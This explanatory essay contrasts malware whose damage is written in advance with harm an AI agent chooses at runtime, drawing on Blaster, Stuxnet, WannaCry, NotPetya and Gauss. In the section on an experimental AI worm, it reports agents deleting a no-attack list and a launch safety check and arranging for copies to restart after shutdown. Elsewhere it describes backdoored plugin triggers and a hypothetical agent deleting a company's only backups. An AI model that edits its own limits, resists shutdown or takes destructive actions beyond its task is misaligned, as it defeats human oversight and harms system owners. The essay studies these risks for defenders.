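# Damage written into malware in advance and harm chosen by an AI agent as it runs

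## What does it mean for damage to be fixed in advance or chosen at runtime?

Malware is software that someone plants on a computer to harm its owner by destroying data, stealing it, or using the machine in ways the owner never agreed to. For most of malware's history, a person chose the harm and wrote it into the code before releasing it, so the damage was fixed in advance. AI agents, which are language models that operate computers in pursuit of a goal, can also choose damage at runtime, meaning while the program is running. An agent can delete a database or break into a server as a step toward its goal, even though no programmer wrote an instruction to do so. The distinction between damage fixed in advance and damage chosen at runtime is not always sharp.

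### A worm and its three jobs

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) defines a worm as a self-contained program that copies itself and usually runs without a user's help. Blaster, which infected Windows machines in August 2003, is about as simple as a working worm gets, and it did three separate jobs.

Blaster spread by exploiting a flaw in the Windows service that lets one computer call routines on another. According to CERT/CC (2003), the incident-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the attacked machine fetches a file called msblast.exe from the machine that attacked it, runs the file, and starts scanning for further victims. Symantec reported that Blaster stayed installed by adding an entry named "windows auto update" to the list of programs that Windows launches at every start. It did damage by flooding a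 Microsoft update address, windowsupdate.com, with connection requests. Security catalogues also treat spreading, staying installed and doing damage separately. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts attackers' behaviour by aim, has separate entries for moving through a network and for keeping a foothold. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduces the catalogue's entry for "impact", which covers disrupting or destroying systems and data.

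The payload is the part of malware that does the intended damage. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines it more broadly as all the code that doesn't spread the worm, including routines that fetch updates for it. The paper also reports that the most common case is a worm with no payload, or one too buggy to work. Such a worm can still cause trouble through the traffic it generates, but that trouble isn't evidence of what its author planned.

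A trigger is the condition under which a payload acts, such as a date, a particular machine or a command. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, printed a skeleton virus with one subroutine for infecting other programs, one called trigger-pulled and one called do-damage. In his worked variant, the trigger is any year after 1984 and the damage is an endless loop. The Blaster worm's trigger was nearly as short. Van Erven (2003), in *Re: Analysis/decompilation of main() of the msblast worm*, read the disassembly (the machine code translated into readable instructions) and found that the worm starts its flood if the day of the month is later than the 15th or the month is later than August. He was correcting another analyst, who had read the same code as a single period from 16 August to 31 December, which is also how Symantec's notice described it.

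Despite that slip, the analysts knew enough about the worm in time to prepare for its attack. Baltes (2003), in *Windows RPC/DCOM*, listed all three of its jobs on a public mailing list on 11 August, five days before the first flood was due. Microsoft stopped using windowsupdate.com, which only forwarded visitors to another address. The Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* (2003) forecast from preliminary tests that Windows machines could still fetch updates, and Fisher (2003), in *Windows Update Site Withstands Blaster*, reported on 15 August that the attack seemed to have had no effect.

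### An agent and its loop

An AI agent is a language model with tools, running in a loop that lets it take many actions towards a goal. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. On its own, a model only turns a context into an output, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function that does this. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) writes this as Agent = Model + Harness, and gives the coding products Claude Code and Codex as examples of harnesses. The term is new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) offers its own account as a synthesis of current practice rather than a closed definition.

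*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness loads the instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far into a context, sends it to the model, and checks the output. If the output is a final answer, the run ends. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, shortens the conversation if it has grown too long, and repeats the loop.

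Suppose an administrator asks an agent to free up space on a server that is nearly full. The model first outputs a command to list the largest folders. The harness runs it, and the largest is a 400-gigabyte folder called "old_backups". The model then outputs a command to delete that folder. If the folder held the company's only backups, the agent has done serious damage with a command that was not in its instructions, its harness or the administrator's request.

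Accounts differ on which part of the agent made that choice. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) attributes it to the model, which breaks down goals and selects actions, while the harness keeps the results within bounds. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* puts more weight on the harness, which determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. Both descriptions fit the deleted backups. Whoever built the harness gave the agent a shell, a tool that passes typed commands to the operating system, and the model produced the deletion command.

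### The contrast stated exactly

A fixed payload is a finite list of pairs that its author wrote before release:

(t₁, a₁), (t₂, a₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ)

The malware performs the action aᵢ whenever the trigger tᵢ holds. Blaster has one trigger and one action (n = 1). The trigger is van Erven's pair of date checks, and the action is the flood.

An agent has a policy instead:

π(a | g, h)

This is the probability that the agent's next action is a, given its goal g and its history h, where h is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the run. In the server example, g is the request to free up space, and after the first step h includes the folder listing. The policy assigns some probability to deleting the backups, some to looking inside the folder first, some to asking the administrator, and some to every other command the model could write.

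Damage is fixed in advance when someone listed the possible actions before release, as a payload's author does by writing them. Runtime-chosen harm is a harmful action that an agent selects in response to what it finds, without anyone having listed its possible actions before release. Responding to surroundings doesn't distinguish the two, because worms can do it as well. Blaster checked the date, and Weaver and colleagues describe worms that search an infected machine for the addresses of further victims. The policy notation even covers a fixed payload, by giving aᵢ a probability of 1 when tᵢ holds and every action off the list a probability of 0.

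Damage is fixed in advance if the code specifies the kinds of action the malware can take, even if its author can't predict the exact results. For example, the SirCam worm attached random files from the victim's computer to the emails it sent. Its author could not have known which documents would leak, but the instruction to attach a file was in the code.

A model is also fixed before release, in the sense that its weights, the numbers that training produced, normally stay the same during a run. With random sampling switched off, the same context should give the same output, so the weights could be seen as one enormous list of triggers and actions. But nobody wrote the entries in that list, and nobody could go through them all. An agent could type about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ different strings into a shell using exactly 100 printable ASCII characters. Nearly all are gibberish, and even in principle the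 harmful ones can't be identified from their text alone, because the harm in deleting a folder depends on what it holds on that machine at the time.

The harness does not supply the missing list either. Someone did write a short list of tools for *Agents' Last Exam*, covering files, shell commands, web access and starting sub-agents, but the shell tool alone allows every command the operating system accepts.

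### Who chose it, when, and who could have read it

People who call a worm's damage fixed usually mean that the author chose the harmful action, that the choice was final before release, and that an analyst could have found it by reading the code. These three are not always true together.

| Case | Who selected the harmful action? | When did the choice become final? | Could anyone read it beforehand? |
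|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and readable (an ordinary worm) | The author | Before release | Yes, in the code |
| Fixed but unreadable (an encrypted payload, or a model with a hidden trained-in behaviour) | The author, or whoever trained the model | Before release | Not without the key, or not by any dependable method |
| Chosen later by a human operator (a backdoor) | The operator | When the operator sends the command | No; the code shows only that it will accept commands |
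| Chosen later by an agent | The model, within the limits of its harness | During the run | No; only the goal, the instructions and the tools |

A malware author can fix a payload in advance and still hide it from analysts, most simply by encrypting it so that they can't read it until they find the key. A language model can also hold fixed behaviour if someone trains it to act normally until a certain phrase appears and then do one particular harmful thing. That action is as fixed as Blaster's flood, but it is stored in the model's weights rather than written out in code. There is also a theoretical limit on what analysts can learn by reading programs in general. Cohen argued early on that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, though analysts can still read a given worm, as they did with Blaster.

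The operator's row matters most for judging what is new about agents. Souppaya and Scarfone define a backdoor as a malicious program that listens for commands, and some backdoors will run any command at all. Code Red II left one open to anybody with a web browser, according to Weaver and colleagues. So malware has been released with its damage still undecided for decades. But a person picks each command sent to a backdoor and has some reason for picking it, whereas an agent picks commands itself. The administrator in the server example had a reason to want disk space but none to want the backups gone.

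The rows sort harmful actions, so one program can appear in more than one row. CERT/CC warned that attack code for the flaw Blaster used also left a backdoor on the victim's machine, so one computer could carry both a flood attack set for a fixed date and a backdoor that an intruder could use later. The choice of harm can also be split between a person and an AI agent, as when a criminal gives the agent a harmful goal and the model chooses how to reach it.

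### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Almost any licensed driver can drive through a village at 100 kilometres an hour. This is a capability, something the driver can do when trying, and a test on a track would establish it. How often a particular driver does it, when late for work or on an empty road at night, is a propensity, and almost nothing about it can be learned from the track test. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish what an AI system can do from what it tends to do. An agent's propensity for harm in a given situation is the sum of the probabilities π(a | g, h) over all the actions that would be harmful there, whether or not anyone asked for them.

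What malware with a fixed payload can do and what it will do are nearly the same. Bugs aside, Blaster's payload did everything it could as soon as the date checks passed, so describing its abilities was enough to predict what it would do, which isn't true of an AI agent.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction mathematically. In the standard model of capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a (here a slope, no longer an action) sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is within a band. In the paper's example, a system chooses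 between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10.

Across six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone, which supports treating them as separate quantities. Their tests were very different from an agent running shell commands, because they covered traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and the purpose-built ones were multiple-choice. Romero and colleagues have since written scales for 28 traits, including need for power and Machiavellianism. A second model rated the test items without seeing the intended bands. It matched them exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 items and came within one level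 at both ends for 83.2%. This suggests the scales are rough, and the exercise checked the items without measuring any AI system's propensities.

Several practical questions depend on where in the table a harmful action belongs. Microsoft could retire one address because the worm's code named it. Defenders facing an agent have to reason from its skills, but an agent can use the same skill to free up disk space or delete backups, so there may be no separate set of dangerous abilities to look for. An investigator who finds the backups gone has to establish whether anyone or anything was trying to delete them. A court may have to decide who is responsible for a command that no person wrote. If an agent can start working copies of itself on other machines, each copy builds up a different history h, so any forecast of the total damage has to cover choices that depend on computers nobody has examined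 yet.

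## How much can analysts learn about the damage by reading the malware?

How much analysts can learn about the damage by reading malware depends mostly on whether the harmful instructions are in the file when they get it, and whether they can make those instructions readable. The Blaster worm was easy to read because its trigger and target were both in the file. Other malware has taken teams of analysts months to read, and at least one well-known payload apparently remains unread.

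### From a captured file to a payload

Analysts usually start with a copy of the malware from an infected machine. Malware writers often pack such files, which means compressing or scrambling the program and adding a small routine that restores it when it runs. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* describes how Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran unpacked Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. They removed one layer of packing and found another underneath. To get past the second layer, they ran the worm so that it restored itself, copied the restored program from memory, and rebuilt a complete executable from the copy.

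The analyst then disassembles the program and follows its instructions to work out what each routine does, including routines that would never run on the analyst's own machine. This can also expose the author's mistakes. A bug in Conficker's random number generator limited its search for victims to fewer than a quarter of all internet addresses, presumably by accident. But disassembly doesn't show what code does if it is still encrypted or the malware has yet to download it, and analysts can misread the code they do see, as one did with Blaster's dates.

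Running the malware is quicker than reading its code. The analyst runs it on an isolated machine, usually a virtual one that is easy to wipe afterwards, and records which files change and which addresses the program contacts. But a run shows only what the malware does under those conditions. A payload does nothing if it triggers only on a later date or on equipment the laboratory doesn't have. Some malware also checks for signs of a laboratory and quits if it finds them.

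To find a trigger, analysts combine reading the code with running it. They locate the harmful routine in the disassembly, trace back to the comparisons that determine whether it runs, then change one of the conditions and run the malware again. This works only if analysts can tell from the file what the condition is.

### WannaCry's domain check

WannaCry was ransomware that spread as a worm. It encrypted victims' files and demanded payment for the key, and on 12 May 2017 it hit hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is an account of that day by Marcus Hutchins, an analyst who writes as MalwareTech. He ran a sample, noticed that it looked up an unregistered web domain, and registered the domain himself. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such domains over the previous year to count infected machines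 and look for ways of disabling the malware. Registering this one stopped the outbreak, but he didn't know that yet. An analyst at Talos, another security group, asked for his sample and couldn't get it to do anything, and neither of them understood why.

A colleague who read the code for Hutchins told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had concluded the opposite. Hutchins tested this by running the sample with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. He then changed a settings file on his test machine so that the connection would fail and ran the sample again. This time it encrypted the machine. The code tries to connect to the domain, exits if the connection succeeds, and does its damage if the connection fails.

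Analysts who knew the trigger still did not know why it was there. It could have been a deliberate off switch, but Hutchins thought it was more likely a clumsy test for analysts' machines, some of which answer every domain lookup, even for domains that don't exist. An answer from an unregistered domain would therefore suggest that the malware was under study. Because WannaCry used a single fixed domain, registering it made every infected computer look like an analyst's machine. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) also reports several theories about the check.

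What analysts learn from reading a fixed payload holds only until somebody releases a new version. Hutchins warned that he had stopped only this WannaCry sample, and that the attackers could remove the domain check and try again. Three days after the outbreak began, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample with a different domain and otherwise similar code. Check Point registered that domain too.

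### The equipment named in Stuxnet

Stuxnet spread through Windows computers, but its payload targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), Symantec's main analysis, lists the conditions a controller had to meet. It had to be a particular Siemens model, connected to an industrial network through a particular communications module. Its configuration also had to contain at least 33 entries with either of two identification numbers, 7050h and 9500h. Both numbers belong to frequency converter drives, which control the speed of electric motors. Fararo Paya of Tehran made the 7050h drives, and Vacon of Finland made the 9500h drives.

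On a controller that passed, the code watched the drives and expected them to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It counted readings, up to 60 a minute, from a starting value of 1,187,136 until the count reached 2,299,104. At the full rate the wait comes to

(2,299,104 − 1,187,136) / 60 ≈ 18,533 minutes,

or just under 13 days. After two more hours, the code suspended the controller's normal program and began sending its own commands. For the Vacon drives, these set the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz in one round, and to 2 and then 1,064 hertz in another. The count then restarted from zero, so later rounds came about 26.6 days apart. Stuxnet also replaced a file on the Windows computer used to program the controller, so that an engineer who inspected the controller would not see the added code.

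An analyst who ran Stuxnet for an afternoon would have seen none of the sabotage, even with the right drives attached. Disassembling the code would have revealed all of it. Falliere and colleagues explain that the attackers could send Stuxnet new code over the internet, but the computers used to program the controllers probably had no outside connection, so the file had to already contain everything needed for the sabotage.

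Analysts could not work out Stuxnet's target from its code alone. Symantec had already found that the malware altered controllers, but according to *Stuxnet targets Vacon inverters*, the company couldn't identify the target until a Dutch expert on Profibus, the type of industrial network involved, gave it a tip. The code contains the number 9500h, which identifies a manufacturer, but this helps only analysts who know or can find out which one.

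Another part of the payload, for a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, caused a longer dispute. Falliere and colleagues thought it was disabled or unfinished because a block of data it needed was missing. *Symantec dossier updated v14* (2011) records that Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, disagreed, and it describes the missing block as data for the motor drives. Analysts later obtained an older version of the worm that still had the missing code. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, says that this made it possible to describe the S7-417 attack in full for the first time. It found that the attack closed valves at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Analysts had wrongly guessed that the target was the motor drives by extending what they knew about one part of the payload to a part they could not read.

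The code may also not show whether a payload did the damage it was built to do. Langner (2011) argued that Stuxnet's code was hard evidence of the attackers' aim but couldn't establish what had happened at Natanz. Cameras had recorded people removing objects from the plant, but he noted that these might or might not have been damaged centrifuges.

### NotPetya and the step from code to motive

NotPetya spread in June 2017, largely through malicious updates to an accounting program called MEDoc. It displayed a ransom demand, but within days several analysts had concluded that its creators wanted to destroy data and had disguised the attack as extortion.

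Securelist's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* began its argument with the installation ID, a string of characters that an infected computer displayed next to the ransom demand. In earlier ransomware of this type, the ID held the information the attackers needed to work out the victim's key. The analysis traced how NotPetya produced its ID and found that it was random data. The attackers could not derive a key from it, so victims who paid would get nothing back.

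*Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* (Suiche, 2017) compared NotPetya with Petya, the 2016 ransomware it was adapted from. The 2016 program reversibly encoded each section of the disk that it changed. The 2017 version did this only for the first section and overwrote the next 18 without keeping a copy. Suiche conceded that those 18 sections are mostly empty on most machines, and called the overwriting sloppy. He still concluded that the ransom demand was a lure for the media.

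The code analysis supports the claim that victims can't recover their files better than it supports the claim that the attackers never wanted to be paid. One reader objected under Securelist's post that the attackers might have kept a table matching each random ID to a key. Another asked whether NotPetya was simply badly written ransomware. About a week after the outbreak, people connected to the attack offered to sell a key for 100 bitcoins, then worth roughly $250,000. To test them, the news site Motherboard sent a Word document that a researcher had encrypted by running NotPetya, and they returned the original about two hours later. They did not respond to a second file. Hutchins asked why anyone with no interest in money would come back to ask for it, while Suiche thought they were trolling.

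NotPetya had two ways of encrypting, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. International Business Times' *NotPetya solution found* quotes an analyst as explaining that with administrator rights, NotPetya encrypted the whole disk, and without them only the user's files, which a private key could unlock. The people Motherboard contacted probably had that key, so they could open a document even though the ID on the screen was useless.

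The disk encryption was also faulty. It combined the data with a long sequence of bytes, called the keystream, which repeated every 4 megabytes. Anyone who knew the contents of some files, such as standard Windows components, could work out stretches of the keystream and use them to decrypt other files. CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* reports recovering 995 of 1,000 files on a test disk this way. On all but one of the disks CrowdStrike examined from real attacks, the method recovered between 74% and 98% of the keystream and almost all of the encrypted files.

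The code is good evidence that many NotPetya victims could not rely on paying to recover their data. It is weaker evidence of motive, because incompetent extortionists could have written much the same code. Suiche's comparison is the best evidence for deliberate destruction, because the 2016 program could undo its changes and somebody replaced that part with code that couldn't.

### What no detector can do

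Analysts worked out all three of these payloads at least in part, despite Cohen's result that no procedure can recognise every virus. In the version of his proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), a virus is a program that infects other programs, and D is a detector that supposedly gives the right answer about any program it examines. Cohen describes a program, which he calls CV, that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D's answer implies:

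- If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs, so it is a virus.

D is wrong in both cases. The argument does not depend on how D works, so a better detector would fail in the same way on its own version of CV.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result beyond viruses to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

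The same reasoning shows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will do damage such as deleting a folder. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Take any program Q and write a new program that simulates Q without letting it touch the disk, then deletes a folder if Q finishes. The new program deletes the folder exactly when Q finishes, so a procedure that could always predict the deletion could also always predict whether Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

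Watching a program run can also fail to reveal the damage, because a harmful routine may wait for a particular input. Cohen argued that recognising such inputs is as hard as recognising viruses from their code.

These proofs rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that sometimes raises false alarms or gives no answer. Cohen pointed out that a detector exists for any particular virus. His example virus put the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infected, so a defender could refuse to run programs that started that way. An attacker who knew about this defence could change the number to 123456. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that most important security problems are impossible to solve in general, and that it is sensible to aim for methods that work well in practice.

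The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. Encryption and missing code have hindered analysts much more than undecidability has.

### A payload that opens only on its target

Gauss, an espionage program that researchers at the security company Kaspersky described in 2012, carries an encrypted payload whose key comes from the computer that its authors wanted to attack. Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* sets out the procedure:

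1. Gauss lists the folders in the computer's search path, which is where Windows looks for programs. It adds the names of folders under Program Files that begin with a character coming after "z" in the Unicode character table, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~".
2. It forms every possible pair from this list and adds a fixed string of 16 bytes to each.
3. It puts each result through MD5, a function that scrambles any input into a short code (a hash), and then hashes the output another 10,000 times.
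4. It compares the final hash with one stored in the file. If no pair matches, it stops.
5. If a pair matches, it combines the same pair with a different fixed string, hashes that in the same way, and uses the result to derive the key.

Analysts could read every step of Gauss's check for its target and still not find the trigger. Stuxnet compared equipment numbers with values that an analyst could look up, but Gauss contains only a hash of the correct folder names, which can't practically be reversed. Guessing the names is slow because each guess takes about 10,000 rounds of hashing. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published the hashes and samples of the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help. They noted that the payload was large enough to hold an attack on industrial equipment like Stuxnet's, but a payload of that size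 could also do many other kinds of damage.

No one appears to have publicly reported decrypting the payload since. In April 2020, a user of a password-cracking forum was still asking whether anyone had (abc882, 2020, *What ever happened with Gauss?*). Someone may have succeeded without disclosing it.

### A payload that arrives after the worm

Conficker was built to download its payload, so the file contained none to decrypt. Every day, each infected machine used the date to generate a list of 250 web domains and tried to contact them for a program to download. Version A began doing this on 26 November 2008 and version B on 1 January 2009. Anyone who knew the method could calculate the list for a given day, register some of the domains and count the machines that made contact. By late January 2009, Porras and colleagues had recorded about 4.7 million internet addresses with version A and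 6.7 million with version B, but they put the numbers active in early February at under 1 million and 3 million respectively.

Conficker ran a downloaded program only if it carried a valid digital signature, which required a private key that the worm's creators kept to themselves, so registering one of its domains did not let anyone else take over the infected machines. Analysts knew when and where the machines would look for instructions and whose they would accept, but not what the instructions would be. Porras and colleagues wrote that the "true main purpose" of the infected machines was still not fully understood. Disassembling the worm could not have answered that question, because its creators might not have decided how to use the machines.

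Version A of Conficker contained one specific task, an attempt to download fake antivirus software, and version B dropped it. In a later variant, Conficker's authors no longer had to rely on web domains to deliver new code. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*, found that infected machines could pass new code to each other and run it inside the running worm.

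Attackers still separate the program that gets in from the one that does the damage. Google Cloud reports that NOROBOT, malware under regular development between May and September 2025, mainly served to fetch the next stage of an attack and prepare the computer for the final payload.

### When a person chooses the damage after breaking in

Comparing a worm with an AI agent leaves out a large part of ordinary computer crime, in which people choose the damage after they break in. Some worms, for example, leave behind a simple backdoor that an intruder can use later. Remote-access malware adds ready-made commands for copying files, recording keystrokes and taking screenshots. An analyst can read those commands in the file but can't tell from it whether the operator will read a company's email, steal its designs or wipe its disks.

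Human-operated ransomware works in a similar way. Intruders get into a network, often with a stolen password, and explore it for valuable data and for the backups that would let the victim recover without paying. They then decide what to steal, which machines to encrypt and how much to demand. The encryption program may be as fixed as WannaCry, but it causes only part of the damage.

Attacks that destroy data can be mixed in the same way. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) summarises a report that the hacking group Sandworm used several data-wiping programs in Ukraine between April and September 2025. The programs were written to destroy data, and people decided which networks to use them on.

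Defenders therefore already deal with attackers whose next move they can't learn by disassembling the malware. If an agent takes over those choices, the differences are how fast it makes them, how many it can make at once, and whether a person is involved in each one.

Malware could do damage quickly before there were AI agents. Hutchins dates the start of the WannaCry campaign to about 8 a.m. UTC, and by early afternoon it had disabled hospital systems across Britain. But WannaCry did the same thing on every machine. Human intruders adapt to each network, which takes them time because they have to read and think about what they find. Defenders can use that delay to notice an intrusion before the worst damage happens. An agent could also adapt to each network, but leave defenders less time.

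Human attention also limits how many computers attackers can handle individually. Conficker's authors controlled millions of machines, but in practice they could only send the same program to many of them at once. One person spending ten minutes deciding what to do with each of 3 million computers would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. With an agent on each machine, the limit would be the cost of running the models rather than the number of people available.

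When an AI agent chooses the harm as it runs, the biggest loss for analysts may be that no person made the choice. People who choose harm can be afraid of arrest, and that fear can shape what their malware does. Porras and colleagues report that Conficker A quit if the computer's keyboard was set to Ukrainian and filtered out Ukrainian addresses when it looked for victims. One plausible reason is that its creators lived in Ukraine and did not want to attract the local police. Outsiders can also contact and test the people responsible, as Motherboard did with the NotPetya hackers. The Morris worm of 1988 did far more damage than its author said he had intended, but prosecutors could still put him on trial.

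People have still been involved in most attacks that use agents so far. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes a case in which AI automated 80–90% of the process and left humans with quality control and minor adjustments. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the decisions AI made, and whoever picked the target and started the attack could still be identified and punished. The threat of punishment has the least effect in cases like the deleted backups on the server, where no person intended any harm.

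## What can be read from an AI agent before it acts?

Anyone with a complete copy of an AI agent can read most of it before it runs. Its instructions and stored notes are ordinary text, and its harness is ordinary code, which analysts can study as they studied Blaster. The exception is the model, because nobody knows how to turn its weights into a list of what the agent will do.

### What the instructions and harness reveal

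Before the agent in the server example deleted the backups, an analyst could have read the administrator's request to free up space, seen that the harness gave the model a shell, and checked which folders the agent's account had permission to delete. From this, the analyst could have concluded that the deletion was possible, but could not have predicted it. The administrator could have ruled it out by removing the permission.

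An analyst can learn more from an agent's restrictions than from its tools. If the agent's account can read the backup folder but not change it, then barring a security flaw, no command the model writes will delete the backups. Similarly, Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on a machine with no network connection can't send out stolen data, even if someone trained it to. The agent's permissions and connections, which an analyst can read before it acts, therefore set an upper limit on the damage. For an agent with a shell, administrator rights and an internet connection, that limit is roughly what a skilled intruder could do from the same machine, so it rules out very little.

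Instructions can also reach the model from places an analyst might not think to check, such as saved memory, startup files, plugins and tool descriptions. Matsuoka imagines a company that runs the same agent on its laptops and its cloud servers. A popular plugin contains a rule to delete every file store and backup within reach when certain terms appear together in a message, and months later somebody sends an email containing them. Matsuoka found no publicly documented attack up to early August 2026 that had gone through all the steps in this scenario.

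An analyst who opened that plugin could read the rule like any other text. But some of what the model receives doesn't exist yet when the analyst looks. The agent saves new notes, opens documents and receives messages as it works, so a copy made on Monday can't contain everything the model will have in its context on Friday.

### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes the best public example of an agent choosing its own methods, a worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built as an experiment. The worm ran on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The model was small enough for a single GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs language models, and the researchers did not train it any further. They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines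 and let it run for seven days each time. Each machine had at least one deliberately planted weakness.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues report 73.8% of the network, but they divided by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 machines.

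Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded, and about two thirds of the failures happened because the model picked a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. The worm still spread widely because different copies kept trying the same machines. Each machine took hundreds of calls to the model, so the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry disrupted hospitals across Britain within hours.

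An analyst who captured this worm before its release could have read a good deal of it:

| Part of the worm | Who supplied it | Could an analyst read it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | The researchers | Yes |
| The phases of an attack and the limits on retrying | The researchers | Yes |
| The tools, including those that install new copies | The researchers | Yes |
| A library of guidance on attack techniques | The researchers | Yes |
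| Which weakness to try on a given machine | The model | No |
| The commands and code for each attack | The model | No |
| Changes to the worm's own code | The model | No |

The researchers fixed the overall course of every attack by dividing it into eight phases, from finding machines on the network to starting a new copy, and writing checks that kept the agent from starting a phase until it had finished the previous one. They also wrote most of the copying procedure. The model had made so many errors when installing copies by itself that they gave it ready-made tools, and with these it installed copies on 88% of the machines it had taken over. So the worm's ability to copy itself depended heavily on code that an analyst could have read.

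The model generated the attack on each machine. It gathered information about the target, guessed its weakness, wrote commands to exploit it and revised the plan when they failed. The guidance library helped it a lot. Three machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended, and the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. For two of the three, a single document of published instructions was enough to take control.

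Someone who read the library could have listed many techniques the worm might use, but could not have predicted which one it would use on which machine or what commands it would run. The model could also go beyond the library, because the researchers encouraged it to write its own scripts. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much of a typical attack came from the library and how much from the model. Guan and colleagues had a good reason to withhold the model's name and much of the harness, since they wanted to avoid helping criminals, but readers therefore have to rely on their account.

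The experiment shows an agent choosing the means of attack at runtime. It doesn't show an agent choosing the final damage. The researchers set the objective, which was to compromise as many machines as possible, and they measured how far the worm spread. They gave it no payload. If a criminal added an instruction to wipe every disk, an analyst could read that instruction as easily as Blaster's target address. If the criminal wrote only "do as much harm as you can", the model would have to choose the damage as well, and nobody can tell from these 15 runs what it would choose. (Malware that asks a language model for code while it runs is an intermediate case, since analysts can read its requests in the file but not the replies.)

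### When the agent edits the part that analysts can read

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, though nobody had told it to. Its files included a list of machines that it must not attack, and at times the agent found the list and removed the machine it was about to target. The code also included a check to stop anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory. This check misfired on some test machines and shut down new copies, and several times the agent that had made the copy deleted the check and tried again. In two runs, the agent arranged for a copy to restart if someone shut it down.

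None of these changes let the worm escape. Guan and colleagues had put the real barriers in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the agent couldn't reach them. They also checked each machine from outside instead of trusting the worm's own logs, because a copy could have altered the code that wrote them.

This weakens the idea that a readable harness limits the damage. A limit holds if something outside the agent's control enforces it, as the file permission on the backup folder does. If the limit is a line in a file that the agent can edit, an analyst who reads the file learns only the limit that the first copy will start with.

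Analysts can also miss something in the readable part. In one run, the researchers accidentally packed the worm with a configuration file that contained the test network's administrator passwords. The agent found the passwords and shared them with the other copies, which then spread much faster. When the researchers tried to shut everything down, they overlooked one copy, and it spread through the network a second time. They left this run out of their results.

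### How much the laboratory setting matters

The test network was an easy target because it had no antivirus software or active monitoring, every machine had a weakness, and every machine could connect to every other. On the project's web page, Guan and colleagues concede that even basic division of the network into separate parts would have substantially limited the worm's spread.

They reply in the paper that these conditions affect how well this prototype would perform, but not the kind of threat it represents. That is fair with respect to who devised the attacks, since a firewall would have blocked some of them but the model would still have written them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small, freely available model with a strong harness can devise attacks at runtime, but poor evidence about how far such a worm would get in a real company.

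The reply is weaker as a defence of the researchers' claim that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power, because the 15 main runs didn't test whether it could keep spreading on GPUs it had captured. In those runs, the worm's requests to the model went to a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. They tested separately whether the worm could set up the model on a machine it had taken over. Starting with the administrator passwords, it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

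### Reading a model's activations

Anyone can inspect the weights of an open-weight model, unlike the payloads of Conficker and Gauss. But a single weight rarely means anything by itself, because its effect on the output depends on the other weights and on the text the model is processing.

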